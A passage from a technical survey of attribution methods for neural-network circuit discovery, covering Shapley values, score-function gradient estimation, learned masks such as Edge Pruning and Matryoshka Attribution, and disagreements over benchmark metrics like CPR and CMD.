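The slope always equals the expected accuracy with *a* kept minus the expected accuracy with *a* removed. At the full model, where pb = 1, *b* is always present, so the slope is the effect of patching *a* alone, which is again 0. Random sampling therefore removes the zero caused by the jump, but not the zero that occurs because *b* can replace *a*. To detect *a*, the researcher has to evaluate the slope where *b* is sometimes missing.

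No single keep probability suits every model. The table gives the slope for one component when every component has the same keep probability t, and the average slope over all t from 0 to 1. The three-component row is the earlier case in which single patches gave zero in both directions.

| When the answer is right | t = 0 (corrupted run) | t = 0.5 | t = 1 (full model) | Average over t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
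| Either of two components is present | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| At least two of three are present | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Any one of ten is present | 1 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.1 |
| All ten of ten are present | 0 | 0.002 | 1 | 0.1 |

With ten components, keeping each one with probability one half is almost useless in both cases, because the answer is nearly always right or nearly always wrong whether or not a given component is kept.

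### Shapley values

The last column of the table contains Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory as a fair way to divide a group's earnings among its members. Computing them directly means removing the components one by one, in every possible order, and averaging the drop in the metric that each component's removal causes. In the two-component example, removing *a* first leaves the metric unchanged, and then removing *b* lowers it by 1. If *b* is removed first, the drop comes when *a* is removed, so each component gets 0.5. The scores always add up to the metric's total change when all the components are removed.

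The link to slopes is a theorem that Guillermo Owen proved in 1972. Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, state it in this form:

Shapley value of component i = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂pᵢ (t, …, t) dt

F is the expected metric as a function of all the keep probabilities. The slope at t = 0.5 alone is the Banzhaf value, another established score. The integral has the same form as integrated gradients, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) identifies as the Shapley value's counterpart for continuous quantities. So integrated gradients gives 0 when applied to accuracy as a function of activations, and 0.5 each when applied to expected accuracy as a function of keep probabilities.

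*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) used this to score 17,216 filters in an image classifier, Inception-v3, with accuracy as the metric. Each filter detects one kind of pattern across an image, and "removing" a filter meant fixing its output at its average. Removing the ten highest-scoring filters cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing twenty cut it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters made no difference.

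Computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating the metric on every subset of components, about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Researchers instead sample random orders in which to remove the components. In a smaller network, plain sampling needed on the order of 100,000 samples. Ghorbani and Zou reduced this to under 10,000 for most filters by continuing to sample only those filters that might or might not be among the most important. They cut the computation by about another factor of ten by stopping each removal sequence once the network's performance had collapsed.

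*Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) applies the method to attention heads and, in each sequence, stops removing heads once fewer than half remain. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) uses the same rule. Stopping early saves computation and keeps the measurements close to the normal model, but redundancy is hardest to detect when most heads are still in place. If any one of ten heads is enough for the right answer, accuracy falls only when the last of them is removed, so a researcher who stops at half would record a value of zero for all ten.

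Even exact Shapley values can fail to distinguish interchangeable components from indispensable ones. In the table, each of ten components gets 0.1 in both cases, although removing one has no effect when they are interchangeable and causes complete failure when they are indispensable. Shapley values also do not necessarily identify the components whose removal does the most damage. Liu, Parilina and Zhao ranked the input features of prediction models, deleted the top-ranked ones and retrained. Exact Shapley values gave the most damaging ranking in only one of the four settings where the researchers could compute them.

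### Estimating the slope from the metric's values

A researcher can also estimate the slope at chosen keep probabilities directly. Call a random choice of which components to keep a mask, m, and let P(m) be its probability. The expected metric is Σ P(m)M(m), summed over all masks. Only P depends on the keep probabilities, so differentiating with respect to pᵢ gives Σ M(m) ∂P(m)/∂pᵢ. The derivative of a logarithm satisfies ∂P/∂pᵢ = P · ∂ln P/∂pᵢ, and substituting this turns the sum back into an average:

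∂F/∂pᵢ = average over masks of M(m) · ∂ln P(m)/∂pᵢ

This is the score-function estimator, which machine-learning researchers usually call REINFORCE. It uses the metric's value on each sampled mask, not its gradient. The only derivative it needs is that of ln P, which the researcher can compute because they chose P. When components are kept independently, the derivative with respect to pᵢ is 1/pᵢ if the mask keeps component i and −1/(1 − pᵢ) if it doesn't.

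With both keep probabilities at one half, these factors are 2 and −2. The table shows the calculation for *a*.

| Mask | Accuracy | Factor for *a* | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Keep *a* only | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Keep *b* only | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Keep neither | 0 | −2 | 0 |

The four masks are equally likely, and the products average 0.5, as they should. But individual samples are 2, −2 or 0, with a standard deviation of 1.66, so reducing the standard error of the estimate to 0.05 takes about 1,100 masks.

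Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from the metric reduces this noise. The factors average zero, so the baseline doesn't change the expected result. Using the mean accuracy of 0.75 as the baseline lowers the standard deviation to 0.71 and the number of masks needed to about 200. The estimate gets noisier as the keep probabilities approach 1, which corresponds to the full model. At keep probabilities of 0.99, the true slope is 0.01, but a single sample without a baseline has a standard deviation of about 10, because *a* is rarely missing and each absence has a weight of 100.

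The noise also grows with the number of components. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) points out that parts of the metric that a parameter doesn't influence still add to the variance of that parameter's gradient estimate. Suppose 144 heads contribute equally to a metric and their effects add. If each mask keeps each head with probability one half and the baseline is the mean metric, the estimate of one head's effect from a single mask has a standard deviation about 12 times the effect, all of it due to the other 143 heads. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the effect takes roughly 14,300 masks. Patching the heads individually would measure every effect exactly in 145 passes. Random masks are therefore worth considering only when effects don't add.

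*What to Do When Your Discrete Optimization Is the Size of a Neural Network?* (2024) gives the explicit form of the estimator for masks over a large network's weights. *Neural Set Function Extensions* (2022) reports that REINFORCE was unstable in experiments on other set functions, even with 250 samples per estimate.

### Learning the masks with a smooth loss

If the metric is differentiable, a researcher can avoid most of this noise by training the masks. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, freeze the model's weights and give each edge a mask z between 0 and 1. The edge then carries

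z × its current value + (1 − z) × its corrupted value

Training adjusts the masks to minimise the KL divergence from the full model's output plus a term that penalises keeping too many edges. Each mask depends on a learned number and some random noise. A sigmoid turns their combination into a value between 0 and 1, which is stretched slightly beyond that range and clipped back, so that many masks equal exactly 0 or 1. At the end, a threshold sets every mask to 0 or 1.

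When every mask is 1, the KL divergence is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero, just as in attribution patching. The zero gradient matters little here because the noise and the sparsity term move the masks away from that point.

The table compares the method with ACDC and attribution patching on a varied version of the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Each circuit leaves out 96.6% of the edges, and a lower KL divergence is better.

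| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | Not run | Not run |
| Attribution patching | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Edge Pruning's running time hardly grows because the number of training steps is fixed. It has an advantage in this comparison because it trains on the quantity the test measures, but its circuits also had the best logit difference or probability difference on all four tasks. Bhaskar and colleagues scaled the method to CodeLlama-13B, a model with 3.9 million edges, using 32 high-end GPUs. One resulting circuit had 1,041 edges and answered 79% of logic questions correctly, compared with 82% for the full model.

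Redundancy remains a problem when the aim is a small circuit. In the two-component example, the loss depends only on the sum of the two masks. If the sparsity target leaves room for only one component, the loss is the same whether training keeps *a* or *b*, and the one it drops looks unimportant. ACDC has the same problem, because which component it drops depends on the order in which it tests them.

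Later methods extend masks to other parts of the network. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) applies them to components ranging from whole blocks to single neurons, and *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) learns masks over weights and edges together. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), learned masks gave much smaller circuits than attribution scores did at every level of performance tested.

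Some of these methods round the masks to 0 or 1 during training. They commonly get a gradient past the rounding with the straight-through estimator, which computes the gradient as if rounding had left its input unchanged. The estimator handles jumps in the mask but not in the metric, so if the loss is accuracy, the gradient is still zero before it reaches any mask.

### Matryoshka Attribution

Most mask-learning methods produce a circuit of one size, so a researcher who wants several sizes has to train several times. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, learn a single ranking that covers every size. The method, named after Russian nesting dolls, tops the MIB leaderboard for circuit finding. Every component starts with a score of 0, and each training step does the following:

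1. Choose a random budget k, between 1 and one less than the number of components N.
2. Find the constant c for which the masks σ(sᵢ + c) add up to k, where sᵢ is component i's score and σ is the sigmoid function.
3. Run the model on a random prompt pair, with each component blending its own computed value and its corrupted value according to its mask.
4. Compute the loss, run a backward pass to the scores, and update them.

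Step 2 is the "sigmoid top-k" mask. With scores of 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives mask values of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives about 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every value rises with the budget and their order never changes, so smaller circuits nest inside larger ones. The budget controls the circuit's size, so a separate sparsity penalty is unnecessary.

Arora and colleagues prove that this procedure starts out as a familiar gradient method. Let Gᵢ be the loss's gradient at component i times the difference between its computed and corrupted values, with both taken in the masked run. This is the attribution patching score, which they call input-times-gradient. The constant c depends on all the scores, so raising one component's mask lowers the others. Including this effect, the chain rule gives

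∂loss/∂sᵢ = αᵢ(1 − αᵢ)(Gᵢ − Ḡ)

where αᵢ is the mask and Ḡ is a weighted average of G over all components. On the first step all scores are equal, so every mask is t = k/N, and the update is attribution patching in a partly corrupted run, measured relative to the average component. Averaging over the random budget then gives

∫₀¹ t(1 − t)(Gᵢ(t) − Ḡ(t)) dt

apart from an error that shrinks as 1/N. This is integrated gradients, again relative to the average, with more weight on the middle of the path. A different distribution of budgets gives the ordinary equal weighting.

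The proof assumes plain gradient descent. Adam, the optimiser used in most of the experiments, rescales each component's update. If its stabilising constant is very small, its first step depends only on the sign of Gᵢ − Ḡ, so a component slightly above average moves as far as one far above it. After the first step the scores differ, so the method measures each component alongside others it has already ranked high or low, which integrated gradients never does.

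Because the average is subtracted, a score of 0 means that a component's Gᵢ equals the average, not that the component has no effect. In the two-component example, *a* and *b* are equal, so both still score 0 under logit difference. If a third component that does nothing is added, the values of Gᵢ − Ḡ are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which rank the components correctly but don't measure the size of any effect.

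Results for one head in GPT-2 small suggest that learning a mask can find components that single measurements miss. Matryoshka Attribution and the other mask-learning methods rated head 6 in layer 9 highly for the indirect-object task, whereas integrated gradients and even real patches ranked it among the lowest. Wang and colleagues had already identified this head as one of the three name movers. If other heads compensate when this one is patched alone, that would explain its low rank from patching, but Arora and colleagues don't test this.

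The random budget also avoids the point where KL divergence has zero gradient, because the model never runs with every component intact. It doesn't help with accuracy, because blending activations leaves accuracy flat between jumps. Every Gᵢ is therefore zero at almost any budget, and the scores keep their initial values.

### Training on a judge's score

For metrics without a gradient, Arora and colleagues combine the random budget with the score-function estimator. In this version the components are groups of weights, and the two "runs" are a model before and after fine-tuning. The masks determine how much of each weight change to apply. At each step, the blended model writes several answers to each prompt and a judge scores them. The method subtracts the average score for that prompt, which acts as a baseline, and divides by the standard deviation to get an advantage A for each answer.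 The loss is

loss = −average of A × (mean log-probability of the answer's tokens)

The method's gradient raises the scores of weight changes that make the better answers more likely. The judge supplies only numbers, so it can be a program, a person or another model. But the method still needs gradients, because a backward pass runs from the log-probabilities through the model to the masks.

Here, randomness in the model's choice of words smooths the metric. Even a small change to the logits changes the model's sampling probabilities, and therefore the judge's expected score. In the two-component example, sampling the answer makes expected accuracy equal to the probability of the right token, which has a nonzero slope.

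This kind of smoothing fails when the model is very confident, because almost all of its sampled answers are then the same. If all the answers to a prompt get the same score, there is nothing to learn from them, so the method leaves that prompt out of the update. The random budget helps by also testing the model in intermediate states, where the answers are more likely to differ.

Arora and colleagues provide the clearest recent example of attribution under a judge's score. They found that a small share of the weight changes from fine-tuning accounted for the behaviour the judge scored, and that the model's other abilities stayed largely intact.

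### What training costs and what the scores depend on

Training doesn't have to take more computation than averaging gradients over a dataset. Matryoshka Attribution used 500 backward passes for heads and MLP layers and 5,000 for edges, while five-step integrated gradients used between 500 and 5,000 for either. Attribution patching needs only three passes in total for a single pair of prompts, but the learned scores describe a whole dataset. Learning from a judge takes much longer because the model has to write every answer, which meant 9,600 answers for an 8-billion-parameter model.

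The training also needs tuning. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports a search of 256 pruning runs, in 32 rounds of eight. Older mask methods need a separate run for each circuit size, and Arora and colleagues estimate that covering all the sizes takes about 50 times as much computation as their own method. Their method mainly needs a suitable learning rate. For individual neurons, however, Adam's usual stabilising constant of 10⁻⁸ gave poor results, and one version trained with it did no better than chance at finding neurons already known to matter. Raising the constant to 10⁻² fixed this.

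Results can vary between training runs. Over three random seeds, the standard deviation of the area under the faithfulness curve was below 0.04 in nine of twelve settings, but it reached 0.43 on a set of hard science questions, where the mean was 2.50.

The choice of loss matters too. The table shows averages over ten tasks for Matryoshka Attribution. Compactness measures how often circuits rank the right answer above the corrupted prompt's answer, and it weights small circuits more heavily than the area does.

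| Training loss | Area under the faithfulness curve | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 1.67 | 0.52 |
| Negative log-probability of the right answer | 1.26 | 0.52 |
| Smoothed accuracy (sigmoid of the logit difference) | 1.19 | 0.53 |
| KL divergence | 0.98 | 0.52 |

Arora and colleagues conclude that logit difference is generally the best loss. But the area is based on logit difference and has no upper limit, so circuits can score higher by exceeding the full model's logit difference. Training on KL divergence favors circuits that match the full model, and an area of 0.98 is close to what an exact match would give. The four losses are almost equal on compactness.

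The scores also depend on which intervention is used in training. By default, the low-ranked components are corrupted and the scores are trained to preserve the behaviour. When the researchers instead corrupted the high-ranked components and trained the scores to produce the corrupted prompt's answer, the resulting circuits did better on tests that made the same intervention and worse on the standard tests.

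## Where the positions disagree and what the evidence shows

Researchers agree on the calculus behind zero gradients but disagree about how often zero gradients make results wrong in real language models, whether non-gradient methods do better than improved gradient methods, and what an attribution score should match.

### How often gradients mislead in real models

The disagreement came up on the forum LessWrong, in the comments under *Attribution based parameter decomposition*. The post, by the research organisation Apollo Research, introduced a way to split a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. For each input, the method used gradients of the network's output to estimate how much each component contributed to that output. Because it took gradients of the output itself, no metric was at its minimum. The method then kept the highest-scoring components and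 trained them to reproduce the output without the rest.

One reader doubted that gradients were accurate enough and asked whether the researchers had compared them with switching components off. The researchers had done this, mostly on a small hand-coded model, and noticed little difference, but they still expected plain gradients to fail on larger models.

Another reader replied that gradient scores are "almost identical" to ablation scores, especially with integrated gradients, and cited a comparison on Mamba. Mamba has no softmax attention, so that comparison can't show how well gradient scores work when attention is saturated, though the reader reported similar results for transformers. The opposing commenter accepted integrated gradients but objected that plain gradients fail when a softmax is saturated. Plain gradient scores would then miss what a network has learned to do reliably,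 which may be its most important structure. Asked for evidence, this side pointed to an illustration by Kramár and colleagues and admitted not knowing how often the problem arises in current models.

Later versions of the method dropped gradient attributions. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) trains a function to predict an importance g between 0 and 1 for each component on each input, then multiplies the component by a random number between g and 1. The masked model has to reproduce the original output while a penalty pushes every g towards 0, so a component should keep a high g only if the model needs it. Goodfire, an interpretability company, says that this measures causal importance more directly than "gradient-based proxies" do. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) added masks chosen to do as much damage as possible, and decomposed a whole language model. This history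 doesn't settle the argument, because the new method also needed less computation and tuning, and it still uses gradient descent for training.

Attribution patching has been more accurate in some tests on language models than in others. On the indirect-object task, where the corrupted prompt swaps names, Zhang and Wang found that its error on the five most important heads was between 15% and 22% in all five models tested. On factual recall it was between 42% and 69%, but there they corrupted the prompt by replacing a word with a random token, which may change activations more than a matched prompt would. In a sample of 3,600 heads and neurons from Pythia-410M, about one estimate in six was off by more than half, judging from the figures they give for their reliability score.

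A zero gradient is only one of several causes of these errors. Edin and colleagues looked for redundancy inside attention. Among the most influential 1% of attention weights, they searched for cases where at least two positions each had more than 1% of the attention and contributed almost equally to the output. They found an average of 65 to 1,200 such cases per input, depending on the model and dataset. It is hard to say whether this is a lot, because a model with 512 heads computes 51,200 sets of attention weights for a 100-token text, and the researchers chose their thresholds only to get a countable set of examples.

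Arora and colleagues compared rankings of whole components and found that the weaker gradient methods agreed with their learned ranking on attention heads but disagreed on MLP layers. If saturated attention were the main problem, one might expect gradient methods to misjudge heads, but this result doesn't rule out saturation. The estimate for a head's output doesn't pass through that head's own softmax, whereas an early MLP layer acts partly by changing where later heads attend.

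Patching a random sample of components with low gradient scores would give a better answer. Researchers would sample queries, keys, head outputs, MLP layers and neurons separately, using current models and ordinary prompts. If none of 300 sampled components had a large effect, the share of misses, meaning low-scoring components with large effects, would be below 1% with 95% confidence. That would be reassuring for heads but less so for neurons, since a model with 300,000 neurons could still have nearly 3,000 misses. Recording the gradient at several points between the original and patched activations would also show which misses came from a flat starting point.

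### Whether non-gradient methods beat repaired gradients

Most comparisons across families of methods use Mueller and colleagues' Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). Its circuit-finding part covers the indirect-object task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. It tests 12 combinations of these tasks and four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Each prompt is paired with a fixed corrupted version.

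If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a fraction k of the model, the benchmark's two summary scores are

circuit performance ratio (CPR) = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

circuit–model distance (CMD) = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

The benchmark approximates both integrals by interpolating linearly between the circuit sizes it measures. A high CPR means the circuits do the task well, and a low CMD means they behave like the full model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* suggests using CPR to find what makes a model succeed and CMD to explain its whole algorithm, including unwanted behaviour.

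Patching every edge was practical in only three of the combinations, and the table shows the CPR that Edin and colleagues report for these. The "information flow routes" method uses neither gradients nor interventions. It keeps an edge if what one component writes closely resembles what the next one reads.

| Method | Uses the metric's gradient? | GPT-2 small, indirect object | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, indirect object | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice |
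|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | No | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Information flow routes | No | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Patching each edge | No | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| Attribution patching | Yes | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG | Yes | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Learned masks (uniform gradient sampling) | Yes | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.17 |
| GIM | Yes, modified | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 |

Exact patching scored best in one column, by a small margin, but clearly scored worse than the repaired gradients of EAP-IG and GIM in the other two. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because they ran the slow patching method on fewer prompts, and because it measures each edge alone, whereas the test removes many edges together. The learned masks have a low CPR partly because their training rewards matching the full model, not exceeding it.

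Many of these differences shrink under CMD. On GPT-2 small, exact patching scored 0.02, while attribution patching, EAP-IG and the learned masks all scored 0.03. Edin and colleagues found that GIM was only about as good as EAP-IG under CMD. They suggest that GIM's lead under CPR may come from separating helpful components from harmful ones, since CPR uses the signs of the scores and CMD ignores them.

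Arora and colleagues report that Matryoshka Attribution has since moved far ahead on CPR, averaging 5.6 on the official leaderboard, which uses a secret test set, against 1.95 for the runner-up. In their own tests on the public data, the method significantly outscored direct interventions, integrated gradients, AttnLRP, GIM and two older mask methods. Direct interventions and AttnLRP were among the stronger competitors, and their component rankings were similar to Matryoshka Attribution's.

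This doesn't favour gradient-free methods, because Matryoshka Attribution learns its scores by gradient descent.

Arora and colleagues also criticise CPR, the score on which they lead, because circuits that far exceed the full model's logit difference can make up for others that fall short. A CPR of 5.6 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits' logit difference rises above the corrupted run's by more than five times as much as the full model's does. By the definitions above, these circuits must have a CMD of at least 4.6, compared with about 0.7 for a random ranking, so a researcher who wanted to reproduce the model's behaviour would not choose them.

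The other flaw is that large circuits dominate the score. The two largest, which contain half the model and all of it, account for 65% of the weight, while those with 1% of the model or less account for only 1.4%. A random ranking scores 0.25 just because faithfulness rises from about 0 to 1 between the two largest sizes.

Arora and colleagues propose a compactness score that instead spaces the sizes logarithmically, which raises the weight of circuits of size 1% or less to about 38%. By this measure, Matryoshka Attribution beat integrated gradients or scored slightly below it, depending on the kind of component. The older mask methods, when trained for a single circuit size, did worse than even plain attribution patching.

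None of these leaderboard results tests a metric whose gradient is zero. MIB defines faithfulness by logit difference, which *Beyond Patching* describes as the typical choice, and researchers generally use the same metric to compute attributions. Compactness judges the final circuits by accuracy, but its attributions still come from logit difference. The benchmark can therefore measure how well a method handles flat or cancelling paths inside the network, but not how well it handles KL divergence on the clean run or accuracy.

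The same limit applies to recent evidence for a fully gradient-free method. Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, first run the model on each answer alone, such as "Paris" and "Rome", and take the difference between the two final activations as a target direction. They then measure how far each component's output moves along that direction between the clean and corrupted prompts:

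score = Δo · Wᵀd

Here Δo is the change in the component's output before its output matrix W, and d is the target direction scaled to length 1. To divide a head's score among its queries, keys and values, the method recomputes the head with all eight combinations of their clean and corrupted versions and takes Shapley values. Saturation doesn't hide a switch in attention, because the calculation compares the head's actual outputs.

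Saurez and colleagues report CPR and CMD comparable to those of gradient methods, even though their procedure considers only the last token position and ignores layer normalisation. The procedure never differentiates a metric, so a zero gradient can't affect it. But it needs a specific pair of answers, and a researcher who has such a pair can usually compute a logit difference as well.

The closest existing comparison under a discrete metric is Arora and colleagues' experiment using a judge to score refusals. They ranked the weight changes from fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model with Matryoshka Attribution, which learns the ranking, and with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that samples random points on the path. Both methods used the same loss based on the judge's scores. Reversing the top 1% of changes raised the judge's score from 2.6 to 84.0 with the learned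 ranking and to 59.5 with expected gradients. Accuracy on a test of instruction following fell from 74.7% to 71.7% and 47.5%, respectively. Learning the ranking clearly helped, but both methods differentiate the probabilities of sampled text, and the comparison included no gradient-free attribution method.

The missing experiment would use MIB's models and prompts but replace logit difference, first with KL divergence from the clean run and then with accuracy. Each metric would be used both to compute attributions and to evaluate the resulting circuits. The experiment would give the same computing budget to attribution patching, averaged gradients, second derivatives, real patches, forward decomposition, relevance propagation, learned masks and random masks. Existing studies cover parts of this. For instance, Hanna and colleagues compared averaged gradients with real patches under KL divergence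 but left out most of the other methods.

Under KL divergence, plain attribution patching should produce only rounding error, so it would be useful for checking the set-up. It would be more informative to compare gradient-free methods with methods that use slopes or curvature away from the point where the gradient is zero.

When the metric is accuracy, the experiment would also need a gradient method that ranks components by logit difference or log-odds, with its circuits still tested on accuracy. If those circuits kept as many correct answers as circuits found from accuracy itself, researchers could usually avoid the zero gradient by changing the metric. Matryoshka Attribution's compactness was almost the same whether it trained on logit difference or smoothed accuracy, which hints that they can. A judge's verdict on free text would be a harder test because it has no obvious smooth substitute.

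### What counts as a correct attribution

Researchers compare attributions with the effects of real patches and with circuits that people worked out by hand, and they test whether the resulting circuit is faithful. A method can do well on one check and badly on another.

GIM did worse than attribution patching in one evaluation and better in another. Zhang and Wang compared each method's scores for single heads with the effects of real patches, and GIM was significantly worse in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, its error was 55%, against 18% for attribution patching. Yet across the settings in MIB, Edin and colleagues report an average CPR of 2.13 for GIM, 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for attribution patching.

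Zhang and Wang point out that GIM was never meant to estimate the effects of single patches, and that a circuit test changes many things at once. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the right choice depends on the causal question, and that they assumed all the interacting scores would change.

GIM's rule for products also changes the size of its scores. Suppose an attention score is the product of a query of 12 and a key of 15, both computed from the same input. Removing the input lowers the score from 180 to 0. The ordinary gradient counts this drop twice, once through the query and once through the key, giving 360, and GIM's division by 2 corrects this. But if a component supplies only the query, the ordinary gradient correctly gives 180, and GIM's estimate is 90.

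Halving every score would leave the ranking unchanged, so it would not lower a method's MIB result, but it would increase the error that Zhang and Wang measure. The size of the scores is not the whole explanation, because GIM was still worse at identifying the most important heads on the greater-than task in GPT-2, the one case where it had the lower error.

Some disagreement between the standards is unavoidable. In the two-component example with accuracy as the metric, scores of 0 and 0 correctly predict the effect of patching each component alone, but not the joint effect of −1. Scores of −0.5 and −0.5 correctly predict the joint effect, but not the effect of patching either component alone.

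Researchers who found circuits by hand relied largely on patching with a chosen metric, so judging methods against those circuits favors methods that resemble that procedure. Mueller and colleagues therefore also used a model trained to perform the indirect-object task through a circuit known in advance. The area under the curve for separating that circuit's edges from the rest was 0.73 for attribution patching and 0.71 for EAP-IG. A variant of EAP-IG that interpolates activations layer by layer reached 0.81.

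Exact patching scored 0.28, below the random ranking's 0.44, so it tended to rank the true edges below the others. This result comes from one model and one task, and the smaller number of prompts may have contributed to the low score. Still, a method could agree perfectly with single-edge patches here and fail to recover the circuit.

A circuit can also pass causal tests without revealing much about the task. Li and Subramani scored heads and MLP layers on 1,000 prompts for each of six tasks and kept the top 10% for each prompt. They defined a task's circuit as the components kept for at least half of its prompts. With EAP-IG, these circuits were consistent, covering a median of 89% of the components selected for an individual prompt. For most tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing a random set of components of the same size and make-up.

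But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the circuits of other tasks. The circuits consisted largely of MLP layers that many tasks share. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but covered only about 4% of the neurons selected for a typical prompt.

The choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. For the same task, the circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an overlap of 0.23, measured as shared components divided by all components in either circuit. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. This makes it hard to treat either method's circuit as the mechanism for one particular task.

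Even with the task and method fixed, the wording of the prompts can change which circuit is found. Wu and colleagues found circuits for individual prompts in which GPT-2 small had to make a verb agree with its subject. The sentence templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits in the same group and almost none between circuits from different groups. An average over both groups may therefore describe a circuit that the model uses for neither. Training sparser models, which tend to have more compact circuits, did not clearly solve this.

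Wu and colleagues are less worried when a circuit that is faithful on average scores very badly on some prompts. Faithfulness is the circuit's change in the metric divided by the full model's change, so it becomes unstable when the full model's change is small. If the circuit's change is 1.1 and the full model's is 1, faithfulness is 1.1. If they are 0.15 and 0.05, the difference is still 0.1, but faithfulness is 3. Extreme scores on single prompts can therefore come from dividing by a small number rather than from a bad circuit.

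A more informative test would measure how well each method predicts the results of held-out interventions, including patches of single components, random pairs and large sets, on prompts with new templates. Some of the models should have known circuits with deliberate backups, so that researchers know where the redundancy is. Reporting the prediction error separately for each kind of intervention would let researchers choose a method based on what they plan to change in the model.
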